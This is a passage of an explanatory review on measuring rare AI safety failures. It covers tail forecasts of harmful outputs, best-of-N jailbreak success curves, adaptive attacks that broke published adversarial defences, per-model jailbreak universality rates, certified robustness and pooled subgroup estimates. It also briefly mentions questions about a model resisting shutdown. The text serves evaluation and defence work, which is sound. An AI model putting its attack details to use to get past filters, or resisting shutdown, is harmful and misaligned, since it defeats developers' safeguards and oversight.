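The theory doesn't establish that γ is zero for these scores, or how large a test must be before its ten highest scores belong to the tail. Jones and colleagues argue that γ is zero by analogy with training. A language model's loss falls as a power law with more optimization, and drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a weak form of optimization. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

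### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They ran these on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p.

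In 72% of cases, the Gumbel-tail forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit was too low in 72%. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the log-normal fit. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as this average, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average error in absolute terms was below 2 percentage points. The average error fell with larger tests, from about 2 powers of ten with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

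The Gumbel-tail method's advantage over the log-normal fit was much larger when forecasting the frequency of queries above a limit. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only for true frequencies below 1/n, where n is the size of the test set. On average, the Gumbel-tail method was wrong by a factor of about 6 and the log-normal fit by a factor of about 4,500. When the tail is nearly flat, a small error in its height becomes a large error in frequency.

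A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a keyword for the substance. The method forecast 75% of the cases in which a deployment query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did. This figure does not measure what share of the method's warnings were correct.

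They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation). On single questions, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged or otherwise combined ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. This suggests that the best curve depends on what the evaluator measures.

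Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Ten scores determine the forecast, so it varies from one test set to another, and a small test may not reach the extreme tail. They give no uncertainty ranges and assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, although real attackers adapt to the model.

Their longest extrapolations covered just under three powers of ten, from 100 queries to 90,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, about twice as far as they tested. (Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen queries, but their deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as their test set.)

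### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors of this method come from. They compare the forecast with the highest score in the deployment set and split the difference into three parts, plus a remainder:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise term is present even if the tail is perfectly straight, because a few random scores determine the line. Its distribution differs between models only in scale, and on average it makes the forecast too high. The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a share of 1 in 1,001, but that score's true share varies from sample to sample and, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is 1 in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the assigned share is off by only about 5%. The method therefore treats the very highest scores as more common than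 they are, which tilts the line towards higher forecasts. This is probably part of why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Assigning different shares can remove the bias but not the scatter.

A straight-line forecast is too high if high scores thin out faster than an exponential tail, and too low if they thin out more slowly. Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but includes lower scores, where the curve may have a different slope.

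The third term appears when deployment contains a risky kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one kind of input makes up 1 in 10,000 queries. The chance that 1,000 random test queries include none of it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten, and almost certainly at least one. If each has an elicitation probability of 50%, the worst query in the earlier example is about 30 times as risky as the 1.7% forecast. The ten highest test scores may still lie on a perfect line, because they all come from other kinds of input.

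The evaluator needs about 30,000 test queries to have a 95% chance of including this kind even once, by the same calculation as the rule of three. Fitting a different curve wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can predict the rare scores from the common inputs alone.

They tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 for one Gemma 3 model to a factor of 246 for another, and it did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

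Those factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, and for tests of only 44 prompts. The ten highest scores are then nearly a quarter of the test, so they extend well below the extreme tail. In another of their experiments, the test sets had 1,000 to 25,000 prompts and the deployment sets were ten times as large. For a similar offensive-word score on one small model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that such scores have a ceiling, which the highest deployment scores approach while the line continues past it. Their checks didn't confirm this for the offensive-word score. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that the forecast errs in a known direction and add a safety margin to correct it.

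### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment, fit the line to the simulated test, and compare it with the highest scores in the simulated deployment. They adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

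A model could achieve this by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the part of each training signal that would raise a risk score.

The main experiment is a password game. A small language model's instructions contain a secret password, and the user's prompts are attempts to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks that an optimizer tuned against the model. A test has 44 prompts and usually includes no such attack, but a deployment set has 891 and usually includes at least one. On new passwords, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk scores, or correcting the forecast without changing the model, reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. The trained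 model also became far less likely to reveal the password.

In a second setting, where an agent crosses a grid with occasional traps, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. The method had a clear advantage only after the researchers added a separate correction to both forecasts.

The first attempts on the toxic prompts greatly improved the forecasts, but the models that the researchers checked had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. With a gentler version, which limits how far training can move the scores, the model answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

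Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower the score by revealing the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. The trained model did not reveal the password in any of its replies.

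This is good evidence that training can straighten the tail for kinds of input in the training data. It doesn't show that training helps with kinds nobody anticipated, because every new test used either the same kinds of input as training or a shift that training could sample. Training also requires scores for sets of inputs as large as the simulated deployment. The method therefore seems most useful to a developer who can collect one large set of measurements and then needs many forecasts from small tests.

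### Repeated attempts on the same request

Attackers can also send the same harmful request repeatedly until it succeeds. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. They keep the list of requests fixed and extrapolate to more attempts on each.

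If one attempt on request i succeeds with probability θᵢ, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ. A simple forecast estimates each θᵢ from a small number of attempts and uses it in this formula. But if all 100 test attempts on a request fail, its estimate is zero, and the forecast predicts that no number of further attempts will succeed. A request with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of withstanding 100 attempts, but only a 37% chance of withstanding 1,000.

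Feng and colleagues instead assume that the probabilities θᵢ follow a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), across requests. The number of successes on a request in n attempts then has a beta-binomial distribution, and the researchers choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Requests without a success still contribute, because the pattern among the others indicates how many of them are likely to have small but nonzero probabilities. Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive N attempts. For large N this is approximately

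C · N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities near zero, so the surviving share falls slowly. (The paper describes this the other way round at one point, but its formulas imply a slower fall.)

The version that did best in their tests starts from the success rate observed at n attempts:

success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) · (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests within 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. Raising the number of attempts to 1,000 divides the surviving 80% by 10^0.3, or about 2. About 40% of requests then survive, so the forecast success rate is about 60%. At 10,000 attempts, the forecast success rate is about 80%.

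This rule relies on the large-N approximation, which is rough in this example. A beta distribution with an α of 0.3 and 20% success at 100 attempts has a β of about 91, and the exact formula gives about 53% at 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues found that β was usually below 2 in their data, which makes the approximation accurate, and they give a correction for larger values of β.

The paper tested its forecasts on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. It used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. According to the abstract, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. The introduction gives 1.25 points for what appears to be the same result, but the detailed results support 1.66.

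Which attack worked better depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters and capitalization did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts the random alterations had overtaken the trained model, and at 1,000 attempts they succeeded on 93% of requests, versus 75% for the trained model. An evaluator who compared the attacks on single attempts would therefore have misidentified the more dangerous one.

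All these tests involved weak defences. Every combination of attack, model and judge had produced failures on at least 72% of requests by 1,000 attempts, so the results are weak evidence about a system that fails on 1% of them. The forecasts also extended only ten times beyond the test. With less data to fit, both α and the starting rate become uncertain. The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues propose for this rule allows for uncertainty in α but treats the starting rate as exact. If the 159 requests are a sample from a wider set, a 20% starting rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

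A beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed, because no θᵢ is exactly zero. Some requests may never succeed, for instance because a separate filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off below 100%. But it is hard to tell from 100 attempts whether a request is unbreakable or has a success probability of 1 in 100,000.

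As with repeated sampling of answers, a judge's occasional wrong flags can make a long run of attempts look more successful than it was. The study's two judges sometimes disagreed noticeably. For random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's success rate was 98% of requests at 1,000 attempts and the other's was 88%. The forecast was within about 1 percentage point of each judge's figure, but it can't show which judge was right.

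Finally, the model assumes that a fixed attacker makes independent attempts, each with the same chance of success on a given request. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes a similar assumption when estimating failure rates from repeated runs of one prompt, and calls it a practical approximation. Shared server conditions can make answers correlated, and the calculated uncertainty is then too small. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates the assumption more seriously, because the chance of success can rise with each attempt and exceed what the curve predicts.

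## Testing adversarial inputs with attacks and certificates

Adversarial error counts an input as an error if even one permitted change makes the classifier wrong. Unlike forecasts for repeated attempts, it doesn't assume an attacker who doesn't learn. An evaluator can rarely check every permitted change, but can bound the adversarial error from both sides. The share of inputs with a successful attack is a lower bound, because each successful attack finds a permitted change that makes the classifier wrong. A certificate proves that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer, so an input with both a certificate and a correct answer can't be an adversarial error. The share of all other inputs is therefore an upper bound.

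Suppose attacks succeed on 400 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, and certificates cover 450 of the others. Adversarial error on that sample is between 40% and 55%. With an exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit at each end to allow for sampling error, the range for the whole distribution is 37% to 58% at 95% confidence. Testing more inputs would bring these limits closer to 40% and 55%, but only better attacks or certificates can determine whether the remaining 150 inputs are vulnerable.

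The gap between the error that attacks find and the upper bound that certificates prove is often wide. Calculating the exact adversarial error is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). *RobustBench*, their public ranking of image classifiers, reports only attack results because certificates often give much looser bounds, especially for classifiers that weren't trained with certification in mind.

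*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of certification. Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists, but at the time none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 internal units. Conservative methods can handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to certify an input even when no harmful change exists, so an uncertified input is not necessarily an error.

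### The record of robustness claims

Most research on adversarial error uses images. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, uses the network's gradient to find the small change to each value that would bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It makes those changes, trims any that exceed the limit, and repeats many times. If the gradient is misleading, the attack can miss errors that exist.

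Many published defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless to attackers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose developers claimed, without proof, that they withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients made unusable by steps without a derivative, randomness, or very long chains of computation. Attacks designed to get around these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

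One of the other two defenses was adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of a failed search. Two of them are that random sampling finds errors a gradient search missed, and that an attacker with no limit on the changes sometimes fails. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be unsound. Athalye and colleagues had included a similar caution.

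The obvious remedy was for developers to design attacks against their own defences. Almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had solved the problem. They picked 13 recent defences that represented different strategies and defeated them all with well-known techniques. Most of the defences provided no robustness.

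The 13 defences were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails. But Tramèr and colleagues chose them before knowing the outcome and reported every one. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting the attack. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated.

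A standard set of attacks can still expose many overstated robustness claims. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%.

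A search for adversarial inputs can easily fail for numerical reasons. One classifier appeared robust because its scores were so large that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a positive constant made the attack much more effective without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack for their ranking and add results from stronger attacks when other researchers supply them. They exclude defences with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop, because no standard attack tests these reliably. The ranking therefore covers the classifiers that are easiest to test properly, and a high position means only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

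Scores have improved slowly. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier in the ranking was right on 66.56% of images under attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 levels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the best of the 98 classifiers in this category, the newest of which date from 2024. The best classifier's adversarial error on the test images is therefore at least 24.7%, for changes that people barely notice. The average error for all 98 is at least 46.6%.

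Robustness also raises the error rate on unaltered images. Bunzel compares the top robust classifier, which is 93.6% accurate on these images, with the best classifier trained without regard to attacks, which is 99.5% accurate. The robust classifier's error rate is therefore about 13 times as high. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. Across the whole category, robust classifiers were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one, but about 8 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

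### What a failed search shows

Suppose a tester makes T independent attempts to get a harmful request past the filter with the same method, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, each attempt has at most about a 3/T chance of success, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 attempts, this upper limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were that high, another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

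The limit applies only to the method the tester used. Someone who studies the refusals and changes approach is drawing from a different distribution of attempts, so the first 3,000 attempts don't limit that person's success rate. If all 3,000 are variations on one idea, they also aren't independent, and the limit is too low.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working method to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no method works. A failed search can therefore support a claim such as "this attack, with this many attempts, succeeded on none of these targets", but not a claim that adversarial error is low.

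The search method can change the measured success rate more than tenfold. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading language models with 500 jailbreaks that experts had assembled and 1,000 that a program had assembled at random from 67 known techniques. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

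| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

The experts' success rate was 12 times that of the random search for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. An evaluator who had run only the random search would have badly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do with the same techniques. The random search was much more useful for finding weak spots, because its success rates ranked the ten combinations of these two models and the five areas in nearly the same order as the experts' did (a rank correlation of 0.93).

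The zeros for the other two models are good evidence that they resist these techniques better than Grok and Gemini do, but they are weak limits on the number of remaining jailbreaks. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 random jailbreaks were a uniform sample of those combinations, finding no universal jailbreaks among them would limit the share that are universal to about 0.3%, which could still be 300,000 jailbreaks.

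The 75% threshold also hides partial failures. A jailbreak that works on half the requests in every area counts as zero in the table. The automated judge effectively makes the threshold stricter, because it missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in the comparison with human labels. If it missed the same share here, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 69% and would not count as universal.

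Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that learn from the model's responses, which are more powerful but take more resources to run. They call their test a minimum standard and say that passing it doesn't guarantee security. A new version of a model can also be vulnerable in different areas. The number of expert-assembled jailbreaks that were universal for biological requests fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but the number stayed the same or rose in each of the other four areas.

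### Red-teaming by people

In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail and can adapt as they go. Anthropic's red-teaming of its newer Constitutional Classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours. Hours are a more useful unit here than attempts because each attempt builds on earlier ones. If vulnerabilities turned up at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate, given one in 1,700 hours, would be from one per 67,000 hours to one per 300 hours.

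The rate probably changes over time. Attackers find the easiest vulnerabilities first, so the next one could take longer, but they also get faster as they learn the system. The range also applies only to attackers with skills, tools and incentives similar to the testers'. A hundred full-time attackers would put in about 4,000 hours a week, more than twice the effort of the entire test. Even at one vulnerability per 1,700 hours, they would find two or three in the first week.

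Of the methods in this section, red-teaming still provides the most relevant evidence about a deployed filter, because people can try any rewording or strategy that real attackers might use. The result is more useful if the evaluator reports how many people took part, their backgrounds, how long they spent, what they knew about the system, what they were paid for, and what counted as a success. Without these details, readers can't tell whether finding zero or one vulnerability reflects a strong filter or a weak test.

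### Randomized smoothing

A certificate can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. Randomized smoothing, the method Cohen and colleagues analyse, works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's predictions. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common prediction.

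Small changes to x hardly affect this vote, because the noisy copies of x and of a slightly altered x are spread over almost the same region. Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the top answer to a noisy copy. The vote can't change as long as the total change to x, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance, is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If the top answer comes up 99% of the time with σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.58.

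The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. For a shift of length r in some direction, that classifier gives the top answer everywhere on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and a different answer on the other side. After the shift, the top answer's share of the noisy copies is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This share stays above one half, so the top answer keeps its majority, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For every other classifier with the same p, the top answer's share is at least as large.

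Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and 100,000 new copies to count how often it occurs. The new copies avoid the bias of choosing and testing an answer on the same data. They then calculate a 99.9% lower confidence bound on p with the Clopper–Pearson method and use it in the formula for R. If the bound is below one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

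Certifying a large radius therefore takes many noisy copies. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). With 100 copies the bound is 0.933, which certifies a radius of at most 1.5σ. With 100,000 copies it is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Certifying 4σ would take about 220,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ about 24 million. As in bounding a rare error rate from a clean test, the evaluator has to show that an event almost never happens, in this case that noise changes the classifier's answer.

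The table gives ImageNet results based on 500 test images. The upper bound on adversarial error is the share of images that the procedure misclassified or did not certify at the stated radius.

| Radius | σ | Ordinary error | Upper bound on adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 43% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 43% | 81% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 56% | 88% |

Allowing for sampling error raises the 51% bound to about 55% at 95% confidence. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize, so ordinary error also rises. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet, but these bounds are far too high to support any claim that adversarial errors are rare.

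Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. That hardly matters for a bound of 51%, but it would for a bound of 1 in 100,000, where wrong certificates could outnumber the errors. Reducing this chance to 1 in 10 million takes only about 2.3 times as many noisy copies for the same maximum radius.

The certificate applies to the vote and not to the original classifier, so the deployed system has to vote on every input. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 copies per image were enough for 65% accuracy on ImageNet, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. A filter that handles ten million requests a day would need a billion classifier runs a day at 100 copies per request. An attacker might also be able to force abstentions, so the team would have to decide whether an abstention blocks the request or lets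 it through.

### Which changes a certificate covers

The guarantee from smoothing with Gaussian noise covers only input changes up to a certain Euclidean distance. Cohen and colleagues prove that this distance can't be increased without knowing more about the classifier, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values (224 × 224 pixels with three colours each). A Euclidean distance of 1 lets an attacker change one value by 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the whole picture changes each value by only a third of a level. Croce and colleagues allow 4 levels per value on ImageNet, which adds up to a distance of about 6.1. Certifying that distance with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 1.6, even if every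 copy received the same label, and ordinary error is already 56% at σ = 1.

Many realistic changes are much larger than this. Rotating a photograph, cropping it or changing its lighting substantially alters most of its pixel values but leaves its subject obvious. *RobustBench* lists spatial and colour changes among those researchers were still learning to define. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on certificates for regions of other shapes, such as ones that allow larger changes in some directions. Even with these certificates, the evaluator has to specify the permitted changes mathematically.

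For the filter, the permitted changes are all rewordings that ask for the same thing, and nobody has a formula for that set. Even a small part of it is too large to check one by one, since a 20-word request with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions. Some defences for language models come with certificates, but Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) stress in *Breaking the Assumptions* that these guarantees hold only for attacks that meet stated assumptions. A fluent rewording of the whole request need not meet them.

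Random sampling can't replace the missing certificate, because an attacker needs only one version of the request that gets through. Even if the filter catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen versions, the 95% confidence limit still allows about 95 billion others to get through.

### From rare errors in noise to nearby errors

For images with Gaussian noise, even a very low error rate in random tests can imply that errors are close by. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, derive this from a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Add noise with standard deviation σ to an image, and let μ be the probability that the classifier gets the noisy image wrong. If μ is less than one half, at least half of all noisy images lie within a distance of

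−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an input that the classifier gets wrong. This holds for every classifier, whatever its design.

If μ is 1 in a million, half of the noisy images are within 4.75σ of an error. The noise changes each of an image's 150,528 values independently, so it moves the image about 388σ in total (σ times the square root of 150,528), roughly 80 times as far. A test of 100,000 noisy copies would still have a 90% chance of finding no errors.

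This is possible because random noise rarely moves an image far in any particular direction. The 388σ is spread over 150,528 directions, with a typical movement of only σ in each. Suppose the errors are all the points beyond a flat boundary. If one noisy image in a million crosses it, the boundary is 4.75σ from the original image. An attacker can move the image straight toward that boundary, while noise moves it almost entirely parallel to the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case, because the theorem proves that errors arranged in any other shape with the same total probability are at least as close to the typical noisy image.

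Making errors rarer increases this distance slowly. At an error rate of 1 in a billion, the distance is 6σ, so a thousandfold reduction in random errors increases it by only 26%. An evaluator who spends a large budget showing that noise errors are extremely rare therefore learns little about whether an attacker can find one.

The formula is the same as the smoothing certificate's, with μ = 1 − p, but the two results don't conflict. Smoothing guarantees that the majority vote around the original image stays the same up to that distance. Ford and colleagues' result concerns the classifier's answers to individual noisy images, half of which have an error within that distance. Such errors don't change the vote because they are a small minority.

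The theorem gives no guarantee about the original, noise-free image. For a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, the formula gives the exact distance from that image to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave similarly, using the noise level at which each network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. The nearest errors an attack found were mostly at about the predicted distance. In one CIFAR-10 example, the formula predicted 0.081 and the attack found an error at 0.159. Since an attack can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

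Evaluators can therefore check a claimed defence by measuring its errors under noise, which requires only random sampling. A defence that moves errors further from the test inputs will usually also reduce errors under noise. Ford and colleagues ran this check on several defences that earlier work had shown to rely on unusable gradients, and none improved accuracy under noise.

The check can also be wrong in the other direction. Adversarial training made one classifier of handwritten digits more robust to small changes, but that classifier was right on only 78.2% of noisy images, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary version. Ford and colleagues explain that this network doesn't behave like a linear classifier, probably because it learned to round each pixel to black or white. They also found that adversarial training can lower accuracy under other conditions. On CIFAR-10 images with severely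 altered contrast, it lowered accuracy from about 85% to 55%.

Errors on ordinary test images are a weaker guide to adversarial error than errors under noise are. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studies a classifier trained on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited data. Its ordinary errors were mostly borderline cases that people would also find difficult, but attacks could find obvious mistakes almost everywhere. Restricting attacks to images that the task itself could have produced reduced the same classifier's adversarial errors by 90%, so the measured error depended heavily on which changes were permitted.

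The geometric argument is much weaker for text. Suppose a template has 100 slots that the team fills independently, and one filling in a million gets past the filter. McDiarmid's inequality, a comparable result for independent choices, guarantees only that at least half of all fillings can be turned into one that gets past by changing at most about 32 slots. That many changes would usually alter what the request asks for, so the result wouldn't be a permitted rewording. A low error rate on random requests therefore doesn't imply that a nearby rewording will get past the filter, and the team has to look for one by attacking it.

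## Applying an estimate to small groups and changed conditions

Attacks and certificates deal with changes to one input at a time, but the whole population of inputs can also differ from the one tested. A team may want its filter's error rate for Portuguese speakers when most of the test was in English, or for next year's traffic when the test used last year's. The test estimate applies to the new population only if we also assume that the groups resemble each other or that the mix of inputs has changed by a limited amount.

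### Borrowing from other groups

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on many topics, with ten cases each, and the error rate averages 2% across topics. On one topic, the classifier gets one of the ten cases wrong. The observed error rate for that topic is 10%, and the exact 95% upper bound is 39%. But a topic with a true error rate of 2% has a 17% chance of producing exactly one error in ten cases, so the 10% may well be due to chance.

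Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups. The evaluator treats the groups' true error rates as draws from a beta distribution, in this case Beta(2, 98), which has an average of 2% and counts as much as 100 test cases. After S errors in n cases, the estimate for a group is

(2 + S) / (100 + n)

One error in ten cases gives an estimate of 3/110, or 2.7%, and no errors gives 1.8%. The weight of 100 reflects how similar the groups are. Under Beta(2, 98), the groups' true error rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the groups differed more, the right weight would be smaller and each estimate would stay closer to the group's own result.

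When the groups follow this distribution, pooling cuts the typical error of a group's estimate from 4.4 percentage points to 1.3. Nearly all of that gain comes from the average, because assigning 2% to every topic without looking at its ten cases would give a typical error of 1.4 points.

Pooling can also hide a bad group this way. If a topic's true error rate is 10%, the most likely result in ten test cases is one error, which gives an estimate of 2.7% and a 95% upper limit of 5.7%. Under Beta(2, 98), only about 1 group in 2,800 has an error rate of 10% or more, so the calculation treats the bad result as chance. Even 10 errors in 100 cases would raise the estimate only to 6%. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which of many topics to work on first. To declare a particular group safe, the evaluator should use the exact bound from that group's own cases, because the pooled estimate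 depends mostly on data from other groups.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) extend partial pooling to tests with several levels, such as questions within topics within domains. They recommend it especially when each group has fewer than 20 results. In one example, the method estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals are almost the same, because pooling changes little with this much data. The researchers report that the conventional ranges are much narrower, apparently because they compare ranges of plus or minus one standard error with 95% intervals.

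The choice of prior matters far more in small groups. In that example, the prior assumes that the domains differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, but thousands of answers easily override it. With an average error rate of 2%, a spread of 0.1 would put two thirds of groups between 1.8% and 2.2%, and ten cases from a bad group would hardly change its estimate.

Luettgau and colleagues also ran language models ten times on each task in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time, so repeated runs provide little information about tasks outside the benchmark.

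*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy covers the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets 180 of 200 questions right and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its error rate on the benchmark is exactly 10%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate for the wider population, the 10% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Running the model more times on the same questions can't reduce that standard error.

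According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in the wider population. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and pool these estimates. The method gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. The wider population also consists of questions like those in the benchmark, and a filter's real traffic may be quite different.

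### Groups that nobody has named

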